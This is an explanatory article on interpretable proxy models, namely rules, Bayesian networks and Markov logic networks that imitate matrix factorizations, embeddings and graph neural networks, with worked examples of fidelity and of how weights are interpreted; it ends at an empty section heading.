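# Markov logic networks and sum-product networks as interpretable proxies for neural and latent-variable models

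## What is an interpretable proxy model?

An interpretable proxy model is a simple model that people can read in place of a complicated one. The complicated model, called the original model, still makes the predictions, and the proxy only describes it. Machine learning researchers also call proxies surrogates, and have built them from decision trees, linear equations, logical rules and probabilistic graphical models.

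People usually want a proxy because the most accurate models are often the hardest to understand. *Towards Extracting Faithful and Descriptive Representations of Latent Variable Models* (Sánchez, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2015) gives two purposes for one, explaining a model and its predictions and finding its mistakes. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 132 methods for extracting readable knowledge from trained models, adds more specific uses, such as looking for correct predictions that rest on an unethical decision process or comparing what two models have learned about the same task.

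### Why a matrix factorization is hard to read

The original model in the 2015 paper was a matrix factorization, which fills the gaps in a large table by learning a vector (a list of numbers) for every row and column. Riedel, Yao and colleagues (2013) designed this kind of model to collect facts from newspapers in *Relation Extraction with Matrix Factorization and Universal Schemas*. Each row of their table is a pair of entities, such as Ferguson and Harvard, and each column is a relation. Some relations come from Freebase, a database of structured facts. About 4,000 others are patterns from New York Times articles, such as "X, historian at Y". A cell holds a 1 if an article or Freebase contains the fact, and most cells are empty.

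To fill an empty cell, the simplest version of the model multiplies the relation's vector *a* by the pair's vector *v*, coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

$$\theta = \sum_k a_k v_k, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

Say the vector for "professor at" is (2, 1) and the vector for Ferguson and Harvard is (1.5, −0.5). Then θ is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and *p* is about 0.92. Real models use more coordinates but the same arithmetic. (Riedel and colleagues trained theirs to rank observed facts above unobserved ones within each relation, so a value like 0.92 is safer to treat as a score than as a frequency.)

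This calculation is easy to follow, but the only reason it gives for thinking Ferguson is probably a professor at Harvard is that 2 × 1.5 is a fairly large number. In *Interpreting Embedding Models of Knowledge Bases*, Gusmão, Correia and colleagues (2018) made the same complaint about knowledge graph embeddings, a related family of models that use learned vectors to score statements of the form subject, relation, object. They asked how sensible an explanation could be if it named "dimension 28" as the thing that makes a fact true. Ciatto and colleagues call such representations "distributed", because a single number means almost nothing apart from the numbers around it.

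A worse problem is that dimension 28 has no fixed meaning. *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data* (2025) explains that transforming all the row vectors by any invertible matrix, and the column vectors by the matching inverse transformation, leaves the completed table unchanged. In the example above, a quarter turn changes (2, 1) into (−1, 2) and (1.5, −0.5) into (0.5, 1.5). Every coordinate changes, but the dot product is still 2.5. Training doesn't rule out such rotations, because they preserve each vector's length and so don't affect the usual penalty on large numbers. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) treats this freedom to rotate solutions as well known. Under one of the two training objectives in that paper, even the angle between two vectors, a popular measure of how similar two items are, depends on an arbitrary rescaling. Someone who works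 out what dimension 28 means has therefore learned something about one training run, but perhaps nothing about the facts the model predicts.

### Fidelity and accuracy

A proxy describes the model in terms of the relations themselves, without using the coordinates. The description is useful only if it matches the model. Fidelity is how closely the proxy's answers match the original model's, while accuracy is how closely either model's answers match the world.

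In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik reported both accuracy and agreement with the network for decision trees that they extracted from neural networks in the 1990s. On a set of heart-disease records, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly. The extracted tree classified 81.8% correctly and agreed with the network on 94.1%. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree classified 87.6% of cases correctly, more than the 85.7% on which it agreed with the network.

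A faithful proxy reproduces the original model's errors, so Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, insists on assessing faithfulness and accuracy separately. A proxy used for debugging needs to copy those errors. If the original model treats every visitor to a university as an employee, a proxy without that mistake won't help anyone find it.

The same property can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate had high fidelity, accounting for 92% of the variance in the network's outputs. But it explained only 67% of the variance in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data. Someone who wants to know what drives medical costs is therefore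 better served by the ordinary linear model than by the surrogate. In a different case, Gusmão and colleagues found that their readable model predicted held-out facts better than the embedding it was imitating (89.1% against 86.4%). When that happens, they advise fitting the readable model to the data instead.

A surrogate's measured fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Burger measures disagreement between a surrogate *g* and an original model *f* as the average of (*g* − *f*)² over a stated distribution of inputs. In one experiment, he fitted logistic surrogates around 50 points near a small network's decision boundary. The average disagreement was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood of a point but 0.109 close to the point itself, where the surrogate was supposed to explain the network's behaviour.

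Two models can give the same answers while relying on different parts of the input. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers can study an open language model in place of a closed one. They compared eleven models on yes-or-no reading questions. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation between outputs was 0.72. When they deleted one sentence at a time and correlated the resulting changes in output, the median fell to 0.45. Their surrogates are large language models rather than simple proxies, but a simple proxy that closely matches the original model's answers may also respond differently when the input changes.

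### Ways of building a proxy

Methods for building proxies developed from work in the 1990s on extracting rules from neural networks. Gusmão and colleagues trace the standard classification of these methods to a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle. Pedagogical extraction queries the original model as a black box and fits the proxy to the outputs. Decompositional extraction translates the model's internal parts. Eclectic extraction combines the two.

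Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, is a clear example of the pedagogical approach. It grows a decision tree one node at a time, always splitting the node where a split is expected to increase fidelity the most. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as the tree gets deeper, because fewer training examples reach each branch. TREPAN makes up the shortage by generating new inputs that satisfy the branch's conditions and having the network label them. In the published experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each split. The procedure does not require the original model to be a neural network.

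The decompositional methods of that period mostly turned each unit of a network into a rule, with the incoming weights as the rule's preconditions. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, objected that single units in most networks do not stand for clear logical entities, so that there is nothing sensible to translate. The same objection applies with more force to a matrix factorization, whose coordinates anyone can rotate at will. Thrun's alternative pushes ranges of values through the network's weights in order to prove that a given if-then rule holds for the network as a whole. (Sánchez and colleagues cite it as decompositional. It does use the weights, but it does not translate the network piece by piece.)

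Proof of this kind requires many rules. For a network that models a robot arm, Thrun's first 100 rules covered 47.8% of the possible arm positions, and 10,000 rules, which hardly anyone will read, covered 84.4%. In *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018) describe the general dilemma that a symbolic model that replicates a network exactly may be no more comprehensible than the network, while one that only approximates it may go wrong on some inputs. They therefore use local proxies, each faithful only near a single prediction. Sánchez and colleagues point out that, in the limiting case, using another matrix factorization as the proxy gives perfect fidelity with no gain in readability.

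Sánchez and colleagues took a pedagogical approach. They used the factorization to score every cell, converted each score to true or false at a threshold of 0.5, and fitted their proxies to the resulting facts. Thresholding loses information because, as Burger notes, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1.

### Rules and Bayesian networks on a small example

Two relations are enough to show how the proxies in the 2015 paper differ. Suppose the original model has filled in "professor at" and "employee at" for many person-university pairs, with the following results.

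| Professor at | Employee at | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.18 |
| yes | no | 0.02 |
| no | yes | 0.20 |
| no | no | 0.60 |

A matrix factorization scores each cell separately and contains no such table. A proxy has to reproduce the table, which describes how the filled-in facts are spread over the pairs.

It is a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of values. Adding rows gives marginal probabilities, which describe one variable regardless of the other. The probability that a randomly chosen pair is a professor pair is 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20, and the probability that it is an employee pair is 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38. Dividing a joint probability by a marginal one gives a conditional probability. The share of professor pairs that are also employee pairs is 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9, compared with 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 among all other pairs.

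The simplest proxy is an implication rule, such as

$$\forall x, y:\ \text{professorAt}(x,y) \Rightarrow \text{employeeAt}(x,y)$$

or in words, for any *x* and *y*, if *x* is a professor at *y* then *x* is an employee at *y*. A rule of this form is false in exactly one situation, when the "if" part holds and the "then" part does not. Taken as a hard constraint it gives that situation a probability of zero, whereas the original model gives it 0.02. Visiting and emeritus professors might account for such cases, or the model might simply be wrong about them; a faithful proxy has to keep them either way. The rule also places no constraint on how the remaining probability divides among the other three rows, so the 25% of non-professors who are employees appear nowhere in it.

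A Bayesian network is a graph with a node for each variable and arrows that never form a loop. Each node carries a table of its probabilities given the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying the right entry from every table gives the joint probability. With a single arrow from "professor at" to "employee at", the network needs three numbers: 0.2 for professor, 0.9 for employee given professor, and 0.25 for employee given not professor. The products restore the original table exactly:

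- professor and employee: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- professor only: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- employee only: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20
- neither: 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60

How much better the Bayesian network is than the rule depends on the measure. Suppose each proxy must answer yes or no for "employee at", given the value of "professor at". The rule answers "yes" for professors and, if facts it cannot derive count as false, "no" for everyone else. The network, rounded at 0.5, gives the same answers, because 0.9 rounds up and 0.25 rounds down. Both match the original on 78% of pairs, so this test shows no difference between them. Burger's squared disagreement compares probabilities instead. By that measure, the rule's answers of 1 and 0 differ from the original's 0.9 and 0.25 by 0.052 on average, while the network's probabilities match exactly.

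The exact match is less impressive than it seems, because a two-node network with an arrow can reproduce any table of this size. Four probabilities that sum to one have only three free values. With *n* yes-or-no variables, the full table has 2ⁿ − 1 free values, which for 4,000 relations is a number with more than 1,200 digits. A network in which every node has at most one parent, and all nodes connect into one tree, needs only 2*n* − 1 values, or 7,999. It needs fewer because it makes independence assumptions. If the arrows run from "historian at" to "professor at" to "employee at", the tree assumes that once we know whether someone is a professor, also knowing whether they are a historian doesn't change the probability that they are an employee. The tree loses fidelity where the original model's answers violate that assumption.

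The arrows also don't show causes. If the arrow instead runs from employee to professor, with a probability of 0.38 for employee, about 0.47 for professor given employee, and about 0.03 for professor given not employee, the model gives the same four joint probabilities.

### The question from 2015

Preliminary experiments led Sánchez and colleagues to suspect that Bayesian networks were more faithful proxies than rules, but that rules might be more useful. They named two other candidates but did not test them. Markov logic networks attach weights to logical formulas, so a world that violates a formula becomes less probable rather than impossible. Sum-product networks compute probabilities through a graph of weighted sums and products. They left open which family makes a good proxy, and how the choice depends on the problem domain, the kind of original model, the users' expertise, and whether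 the users want to debug the model or understand it.

These conditions can conflict. A statistician can easily read a table of conditional probabilities, but Sánchez and colleagues concede that it is not intuitive for a non-expert. Someone looking for errors may need only a few rules that expose some bad inferences, even if the rules reproduce the rest of the model poorly, but someone deciding how far to trust a particular prediction needs accurate probabilities. The 2015 paper also raises the question of how to measure whether a proxy is useful for debugging, which a fidelity score does not settle.

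## How well do rules and Bayesian networks work as proxies?

In their 2015 experiment, Sánchez and colleagues found that a Bayesian network imitated a matrix factorization much better than a set of logical rules did, but the rules led them to discover a mistake in the factorization. The experiment was preliminary, and later researchers have developed both kinds of proxy much further, mostly separately.

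### The 2015 experiment

Cutting the factorization's scores at 0.5 left 39,864 true facts spread over 4,111 relations, or just under ten per relation.

Each rule had one relation on either side of the arrow, and both relations applied to the same pair of entities. To choose the rules, Sánchez and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two relations hold together with how often they would if they were independent:

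$$\text{PMI}(b,h) = \log \frac{P(b,h)}{P(b)\,P(h)}$$

In the earlier example, "professor at" and "employee at" both hold for 0.18 of pairs. If they were independent, both would hold for 0.20 × 0.38 = 0.076 of pairs, so they co-occur about 2.4 times as often as chance would predict. The researchers set a low threshold of 0.1 because the data were so sparse, which gave them 4,086 rules. To make predictions, they applied the rules to the observed facts, then to the resulting facts, and so on until no new facts appeared.

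This is about the simplest possible way to pick rules, as they acknowledge, and it has some odd effects. The PMI formula is symmetric, so "professors are employees" and "employees are professors" get the same score, although the first holds for 90% of cases in the example and the second for only 47%. The extracted rules also include "play ⇒ win against", "play ⇒ lose to" and "win against ⇒ victory over". Applied to a single observed game, they imply that the same side won, lost and had a victory over its opponent.

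The Bayesian network was harder to learn. Finding the best structure for one is NP-hard, so exact methods become impractical as the number of variables grows. Approximate methods also failed to produce useful, interpretable networks from more than 4,000 variables. Sánchez and colleagues therefore allowed each relation at most one parent, which makes the network a tree. The best tree is the loop-free set of links with the largest total mutual information between linked relations (the maximum spanning tree). The time needed to find it grows only with the square of the number of relations.

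Each link in the tree has two probabilities. For example, on the link from "trip to" to "visit to", "visit to" is true for about 74% of the pairs for which "trip to" is true, and false for 99.8% of the pairs for which "trip to" is false. The second probability is close to 1 on every published link because almost every fact in the table is false. The first is more informative but is often based on only a handful of pairs.

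To measure fidelity, the researchers treated the factorization's predictions on test data as the truth. Precision is the share of a proxy's positive answers that the factorization also gives, and recall is the share of the factorization's positive answers that the proxy also gives. They published the results as curves without a summary number, and called the tree's performance "much superior" to that of the rules. They attributed the rules' poor performance to brittleness, since a rule that holds 74% of the time is still applied every time its conditions are met.

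### Why only the rules showed the mistake

One of the 4,086 rules was "move to ⇒ contained by". The factorization had apparently learned that if an article describes X as moving to Y, then Y contains X in Freebase's geographical sense. Anyone who reads the rule can see that this is wrong. The tree had no link between the two relations, so it captured the error only indirectly, through other relations.

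One likely reason is that the two proxies choose their links differently. Pointwise mutual information scores only the case where both relations are true. The mutual information used to build the tree averages over all four combinations of true and false, so it favours common relations. If two relations each hold for one pair in a thousand, and always for the same pairs, their pointwise score is about eight times that of "professor at" and "employee at" in the example above, but their mutual information is about a nineteenth as large. A tree also allows only one path between any two relations, so it drops even a strong link if stronger links already connect them.

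The discovery is less certain than it sounds because the rules have poor fidelity. Sánchez and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far the rules apply to the factorization. A suspicious rule is best treated as a lead to check by counting how often the factorization itself predicts "contained by" for pairs with "move to". This count takes little effort, so a false lead wastes little work.

Both proxies were also long. A tree over 4,111 relations has 4,110 links, almost exactly the number of rules. A single rule is easier to read than a link with its two probabilities, but 4,000 of either is too many to read.

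### What the threshold and the tree leave out

The tree learns from the factorization's scores after they are thresholded at 0.5, so its 74% for "visit to" is the share of "trip to" pairs that passed the threshold, not their average score. If the factorization gave "employee at" a score of 0.55 for every professor, the tree would learn a probability of about 1, whereas scores of 0.45 would lead it to learn a probability of about 0. The fidelity test also used thresholded predictions, so it could not detect the difference.

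Allowing only one parent causes a different problem. Suppose that 10% of pairs of teams have played each other once, and that the first-named team won half of those games and lost the other half. The best tree links "play" to "win against" and "play" to "lose to". Given that two teams played, it treats winning and losing as independent, so it assigns a probability of 0.25 to the first team doing both and 0.25 to it doing neither. Linking "win against" directly to "lose to" would fix this, but would require removing one of the links to "play". The 2015 rules could not express losing as depending on both playing and winning either, because each rule had only one condition.

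### Rules for recommender systems

In *Explanation Mining*, Peake and Wang (2018) applied the same pedagogical approach to a recommender system. They trained association rules of the form "people who liked X also like Y" on the output of a user-item matrix factorization, and reported high fidelity on an industry dataset.

Coba, Confalonieri and Zanker (2022), in *recoXplainer*, reimplemented the method and extended it to other recommenders. For each user, their program keeps the rules whose "if" part the user has already chosen and whose "then" part is new to that user. It then ranks these rules, for example by lift, which is the ratio inside the PMI formula, and takes the items at the top of the list. With *L* for the original model's recommendations and *P* for the proxy's, they define fidelity as

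$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{|L \cap P|}{|L|}$$

On a set of a million film ratings, fidelity was low when the proxy made few suggestions and rose as it made more. Coba and colleagues point out that more suggestions need more rules, which makes the proxy harder to read. The fidelity measure is also a kind of recall, with no penalty for wrong suggestions, so a proxy that recommended every film would score a perfect 1. The precision-recall curves of 2015 were a stricter test because precision falls when a proxy makes wrong suggestions.

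Fidelity also depends on which model the rules imitate. In *Learning Post-Hoc Causal Explanations for Recommendation* (2020), association rules matched the recommender FPMC significantly better than they matched two others, GRU4Rec and Caser. FPMC directly learns which items tend to follow which, and an association rule expresses nearly the same thing. A high score may therefore show only that the original model was simple. Tao, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The FacT*, objected more generally that after-the-fact explanations of latent factor models are not guaranteed to be faithful. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (November 2025) described standard benchmarks for the fidelity of recommender explanations as significantly underexplored, so it is hard to compare the numbers in different papers.

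### Rules that name particular things

The 2015 rules contained only variables, so they could express "anyone born in a place lives there" but nothing specific to Chicago. Galárraga (2023), in *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, tested whether rules that mention particular entities make better proxies, and whether fitting rules to one region of the graph at a time helps.

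His method also starts by thresholding the embedding's scores. A rule miner then looks for rules of up to three statements that predict what the embedding accepts or rejects. A logistic regression gives each rule a weight, so many imperfect rules can contribute to one answer. This removes much of the brittleness of the 2015 rules, where a single match determined the answer.

Galárraga measured fidelity mainly by ROC-AUC, the probability that the proxy gives a higher score to a random fact that the embedding accepts than to a random fact that it rejects. Random guessing gives 0.5. The results for three embedding models on FB15k-237, a benchmark drawn from Freebase, were as follows.

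| Embedding | Variables only, whole graph | Variables only, by region | With named entities, whole graph | With named entities, by region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| TransE | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| HolE | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Splitting the graph into regions made very little difference. Naming entities in the rules made a large difference, but it also raised the number of rules mined for TransE from about 1,000 to 193,000, of which 134,000 received a nonzero weight. For ComplEx, the method still found rules for only 58 of the 237 relations, up from 18.

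The rules did not score as high on other datasets either. On the benchmarks WN18RR and YAGO3-10, the miner found no variable-only rules, and rules with named entities, fitted to the whole graph, scored between 0.51 and 0.71. Galárraga attributes the lack of variable-only rules to the small number of relations in these datasets (11 and 37), which leaves few regularities between relations to find. High fidelity on true-or-false questions also did not guarantee high fidelity on rankings. On FB15k-237, the whole-graph rules with named entities scored only 0.22 to 0.31, where 1 is perfect, when ranking possible subjects for a given relation and object, such as people who might have a given nationality.

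Some individual rules exposed faults, as "move to ⇒ contained by" did. One of the top-ranked rules for ComplEx was that if someone's profession is author, their gender is male. A rule can express this bias only if it includes named entities, such as "author" and "male". The rules also seem to describe the trained models and not just their shared data. Galárraga found rules with named entities for 47 relations in ComplEx, and only 3 of those relations had any rule in common with TransE.

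He cautions that the rules reflect regularities that an embedding preserves and do not show what causes its predictions. *eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2024) addresses causes more directly. It uses rules to pick out the training facts behind a prediction, then deletes those facts and retrains the embedding to see whether the prediction gets worse.

### Rules with guarantees

All of these rules are approximate. In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) looked for rules that hold without exception. A graph neural network gives every node in a graph a vector and repeatedly updates it with information from the node's neighbours. A rule is sound for such a network if, on every possible dataset, the network predicts every fact the rule derives.

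Morris and Horrocks restrict themselves to networks that average over neighbours and have no negative weights. For these networks, and for rules of a certain simple form, a single test can establish whether a rule holds on every possible dataset. The test runs the network on the smallest dataset that satisfies the rule's conditions, where neighbours have no properties unless the rule requires them. If the network predicts the rule's conclusion there, it will predict it on every dataset that satisfies those conditions, because real neighbours can only raise the average above what a neighbour with no properties contributes.

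On FB237v1, a small knowledge graph benchmark, the researchers found an average of 136 sound rules with a single condition per trained network. Another 29 rules, on average, had no conditions, so the network predicted the relation for every pair it considered. A network trained on university records had learned the absurd rule that everything is a publication. Unlike the "move to" rule, these rules need no follow-up check, because the network provably follows them.

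On about half of the datasets, though, the networks had almost no sound rules. The most striking case was WN-sym, whose makers had added facts by applying symmetry rules (if X is similar to Y, then Y is similar to X). The networks classified every test case correctly, yet had an average of 0.4 sound rules each. Morris and Horrocks prove that rules of this kind can be sound for their networks only if they keep the two entities in the same order, so symmetry rules cannot be sound. A network's predictions can therefore match a rule on all the available data even if the rule does not hold for the network in general.

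For individual predictions they can always construct a sound rule by describing the surroundings of the node in full. On the university data, such rules had 25 conditions on average. Trying simpler rules first brought the average down to 11, which is still a lot to read. (Some of these networks also compute things that no first-order formula can express, such as whether at least half of a node's neighbours have some property, so no set of rules could replace them exactly.)

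Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LOGICXGNN*, give up the guarantee to explain the overall behaviour of ordinary graph neural networks. Their method describes each node by the shape of its neighbourhood and by whether a few decisive coordinates of the vector the network computes for it are high or low. A decision tree then learns which combinations of these descriptions lead to which prediction, and further decision trees translate the descriptions into input features, such as types of atom.

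Geng and colleagues also measured fidelity on the graphs that the user sees. Earlier rule explainers for these networks measured it on the abstract concepts they learned, and only afterwards picked an example graph to show what each concept meant. GraphTrail, an explainer from 2024, had reported 66% fidelity on Mutagenicity, a set of molecules, but none of the fragments it showed was chemically possible. It scored exactly 50% on BBBP, another set of molecules. Its fragments matched none of the molecules, so it put them all in the same class, which was right for all of one class and none of the other.

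By this measure, LogicXGNN scored 81% on Mutagenicity, 85% on BBBP and between 74% and 83% on three other standard benchmarks. On larger datasets, its scores ranged from 87% on Reddit to 60% on Twitch, the latter not far above the score from always giving the same answer. On artificial graphs with a known rule (a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains at least two of three shapes), it recovered part of the rule with a decision tree of depth 5 and all of it with a tree of depth 10.

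These numbers are good for readable rules, but the rules still fail to match roughly one in five of the network's predictions on the standard benchmarks. In an earlier draft of the same work, *Extracting Interpretable Logic Rules from Graph Neural Networks*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) called the rules a "functional equivalent" of the network but also reported that they could beat it on accuracy. These claims conflict, because an equivalent proxy would copy the network's errors.

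### Bayesian networks for single predictions

Sanchez, first author of the 2015 paper, lists his later work on extracting Bayesian networks, rules and decision trees from factorizations. Other researchers have avoided learning a network over thousands of variables by building a small one for each prediction.

*An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2020) introduced LINDA-BN, which works on ordinary tables of features. It takes one input, such as a patient's record, makes 300 slightly altered copies, and uses the original model to classify each copy. It then sorts each feature's values into four bands and searches for a Bayesian network that fits the results. Because there are few variables, an approximate search is practical and a node can have several parents. If the network has more than ten nodes, the user sees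 only the Markov blanket of the prediction, meaning its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once these are known, the remaining features make no difference to the prediction in the fitted network.

Moreira and colleagues sorted the Bayesian networks into four patterns meant to show how far to trust a prediction. In the most reassuring pattern, the features point towards the prediction and its probability is close to 1. The other three indicate that the prediction is uncertain, that the altered copies mostly fall into the opposite class, or that the features have no bearing on the result. They did not report how closely the networks matched the original model.

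The patterns were poor at warning of mistakes. For a neural network that predicted diabetes with 74% accuracy, the reassuring pattern appeared for 76% of the true positives in the test set, but also for 57% of the false positives and 86% of the false negatives. This is expected because the method measures whether a prediction is stable under small changes, and a wrong prediction can also be stable. The patterns also depended on the size of the changes. 92% of cases looked reassuring when the changes were very small, but almost 80% looked uncertain when the changes reached half of each feature's range. The Bayesian network therefore reflects both the model and an arbitrary choice of neighbourhood.

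*PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) is a similar tool for graph neural networks. According to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Intersect Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2022), it repeatedly scrambles the features of some randomly chosen nodes and records which nodes it scrambled and the effect on the prediction. It then uses Markov blankets to narrow down the variables and fits a Bayesian network to those that remain. The network can give, for example, the probability that the prediction changes when nodes 3 and 7 are scrambled together, which separate importance scores for the nodes can't provide.

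Some evaluations do not use the conditional probabilities, which are the main reason for choosing a Bayesian network. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, treats the output of PGM-Explainer as a "hard mask", a list of which nodes matter and which do not.

### What each family still lacks

Rules have become much more faithful since 2015, but they still lack a general way to combine uncertain evidence. "Play ⇒ win against" and "play ⇒ lose to" can't both be right about a single game, and logic alone gives no probability for either outcome. Galárraga's weights deal with this for one relation at a time. LogicXGNN's decision trees prevent conflicts by ensuring that only one rule applies to each graph. Neither method produces a joint distribution, in which learning one fact changes the probabilities of all the others.

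A Bayesian network does provide a joint distribution, but the 2015 network had to be a tree to cover the whole factorization, and the later ones can have richer structures only because each describes a single prediction. These networks also have no counterpart to the variables *x* and *y* in a rule. Each node in the 2015 tree stands for a relation between the same two entities. Galárraga's miner found the rule that a person's nationality is usually that of the country containing their birthplace, which the tree cannot express because the rule involves a third entity, the birthplace.

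## What does a Markov logic network add to rules?

A Markov logic network (MLN) is a set of logical formulas, each with a weight. The formulas can contain variables and can include a third entity, as the birthplace rule does, and together the weighted formulas define one joint distribution. The 2015 rules and the 2015 tree each had only some of these features. But a weight is hard to interpret on its own, and its effect can change with the number of objects.

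### How weighted formulas define probabilities

Richardson and Domingos introduced the representation in *Markov Logic Networks* (2006) to make logic less brittle. A world here is a complete list of which facts are true and which are false. In a Markov logic network, each violation of a formula makes a world less probable but not impossible.

The formulas give probabilities only once there is a set of objects to apply them to. Grounding replaces the variables in each formula by particular objects, in every possible way. With two people, Anna and Bob, the formula "smokers get cancer" has two groundings. "Friends of friends are friends" has three variables and so has eight. With 1,000 people it has a billion, as Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017), in *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, point out. The probability of a world *x* is

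$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(x)\Big)$$

where *n*ᵢ(*x*) is the number of groundings of formula *i* that are true in *x*, and *w*ᵢ is the formula's weight. *Z*, the partition function, is the sum of the exponential term over all possible worlds. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1, though computing it exactly is rarely practical for a large domain.

An MLN is a template for a Markov network, which resembles a Bayesian network without arrows. Two facts are directly linked if they appear together in some ground formula. Markov networks don't have the Bayesian network's restriction against directed cycles, which helps when modeling relations like friendship, where each friendship can depend on the others.

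### The professor example

Three formulas are enough to reproduce the earlier table for "professor at" and "employee at": the rule that professors are employees, "professor at" by itself, and "employee at" by itself. Richardson and Domingos recommend adding every relation as its own formula, because the formula's weight can then roughly account for how common the relation is.

The weights follow from ratios between rows of the table. "Employee only" and "neither" differ only in the formula "employee at", so its weight is ln(0.20/0.60), or about −1.10. "Both" and "employee only" differ only in "professor at", so its weight is ln(0.18/0.20), or about −0.11. Given these two weights, the rule's weight must be ln 27, or about 3.30.

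| Professor at | Employee at | True formulas | Exponential of summed weights | Divided by *Z* = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | all three | 8.1 | 0.18 |
| yes | no | "professor at" | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| no | yes | rule, "employee at" | 9 | 0.20 |
| no | no | rule | 27 | 0.60 |

The match is exact, even for the 2% of pairs that the hard rule made impossible. This is expected, as it was with the two-node Bayesian network, because three weights can always fit three free values.

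### What a weight means

Richardson and Domingos describe a formula's weight as the log-odds between a world where the formula is true and one where it is false, "other things being equal". (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are an event's probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.) But other things are rarely equal: making the professor rule false, for example, requires making "professor at" true and "employee at" false, and both of those have weights too.

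The value 3.30 is ln 27, where 27 is the odds that a professor is an employee (9 to 1) divided by the odds that anyone else is (1 to 3). It differs from the log odds that a professor is an employee, which are ln 9, or about 2.20, since 90% of professors are employees. It also differs from the log odds that the implication is true. The implication is true for 98% of pairs, which gives odds of 49 to 1, and ln 49 is about 3.89.

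Removing the other two formulas changes what the weight means. Richardson and Domingos work through an MLN with only the formula R(x) ⇒ S(x) and find that the probability of S given R is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). In that network, a weight of 2.20 does mean that 90% of professors are employees. But the three worlds that satisfy the rule are equally probable, so about 36% of pairs would be professor pairs instead of 20%.

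The weight also doesn't show which way the rule runs. If "employees are professors" replaces "professors are employees", the MLN can still match the table exactly, with a weight of 3.30 on the new rule, −3.40 on "professor at" and 2.20 on "employee at", even though only 47% of employees are professors. If an MLN contains both rules, any division of the 3.30 between them gives the same probabilities, as long as the other two weights are adjusted to compensate. A penalty on large weights, which Richardson and Domingos use in training, would pick out one division, but nothing in the data favors that division over the others.

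Listing how often each formula holds may be a better way to present the network. Richardson and Domingos note that the probabilities of all the formulas determine the weights. This assumes that no formula is redundant, as the second rule was. In the example, the frequencies are 98% for the rule, 20% for "professor at" and 38% for "employee at", and these contain the same information as the weights 3.30, −0.11 and −1.10. The parameters of a Bayesian network are already probabilities, but only because its structure is much more restricted.

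### What the formulas can express

Ordinary logic is a special case of Markov logic. If the formulas are satisfiable and their weights are all equal and grow without limit, the probability of any world that violates a formula goes to zero, and the remaining worlds become equally probable.

Hard and soft formulas can also appear together. In the earlier example of the teams, the tree allowed a team to win and lose the same game, or to do neither. An MLN can rule these results out with hard formulas: a team wins or loses only if it played, and a team that played did exactly one of the two. Three worlds remain for each pair. A weight of −ln 18, about −2.89, on "play" then gives them their correct probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. (Even this weight isn't the log-odds of having played, which are −2.20, because two of the three worlds contain a game.)

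In principle, an MLN can represent any distribution over a finite set of yes-or-no variables. Richardson and Domingos prove this by writing one formula for each combination of values and weighting it by the logarithm of that combination's probability. The professor table needs four such formulas. The 4,111 relations of the 2015 experiment would need one for every row of their full joint table. The proof therefore shows that a perfectly faithful MLN exists for those relations, but the one it constructs would be too large for anyone to read.

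In practice, the variables are more useful. The birthplace rule is a single formula,

$$\text{bornIn}(x,y) \wedge \text{containedBy}(y,z) \Rightarrow \text{nationality}(x,z)$$

and it applies to every person, city and country in the domain. Singla and Domingos (2007), in *Markov Logic in Infinite Domains*, give "friends of friends are usually friends" as a dependency that takes one formula in Markov logic but has no compact form in probabilistic relational models, which are templates for Bayesian networks.

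Templates for Bayesian networks have their own advantages, however. Koponen (2025), in *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks*, compared MLNs whose formulas contain no "for all" or "there exists" with a class of templates called lifted Bayesian networks. She proved that each can define distributions, over ever larger sets of objects, that the other cannot. In one example, the probability that a person has the flu depends on how many others have it. An MLN can express this using only the property "has the flu", but a lifted Bayesian network cannot. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which covers one fixed set of variables at a time, whereas a template has to work for every number of objects with the same few formulas.

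An MLN also softens only whole formulas. *Recursive Random Fields* points out that everything inside a formula remains purely logical. If a rule has five conditions, a case that meets four of them counts the same as a case that meets none. The paper's alternative allows the parts of a formula to be MLNs themselves, and can represent many distributions exponentially more compactly.

### Learning the weights from a model's answers

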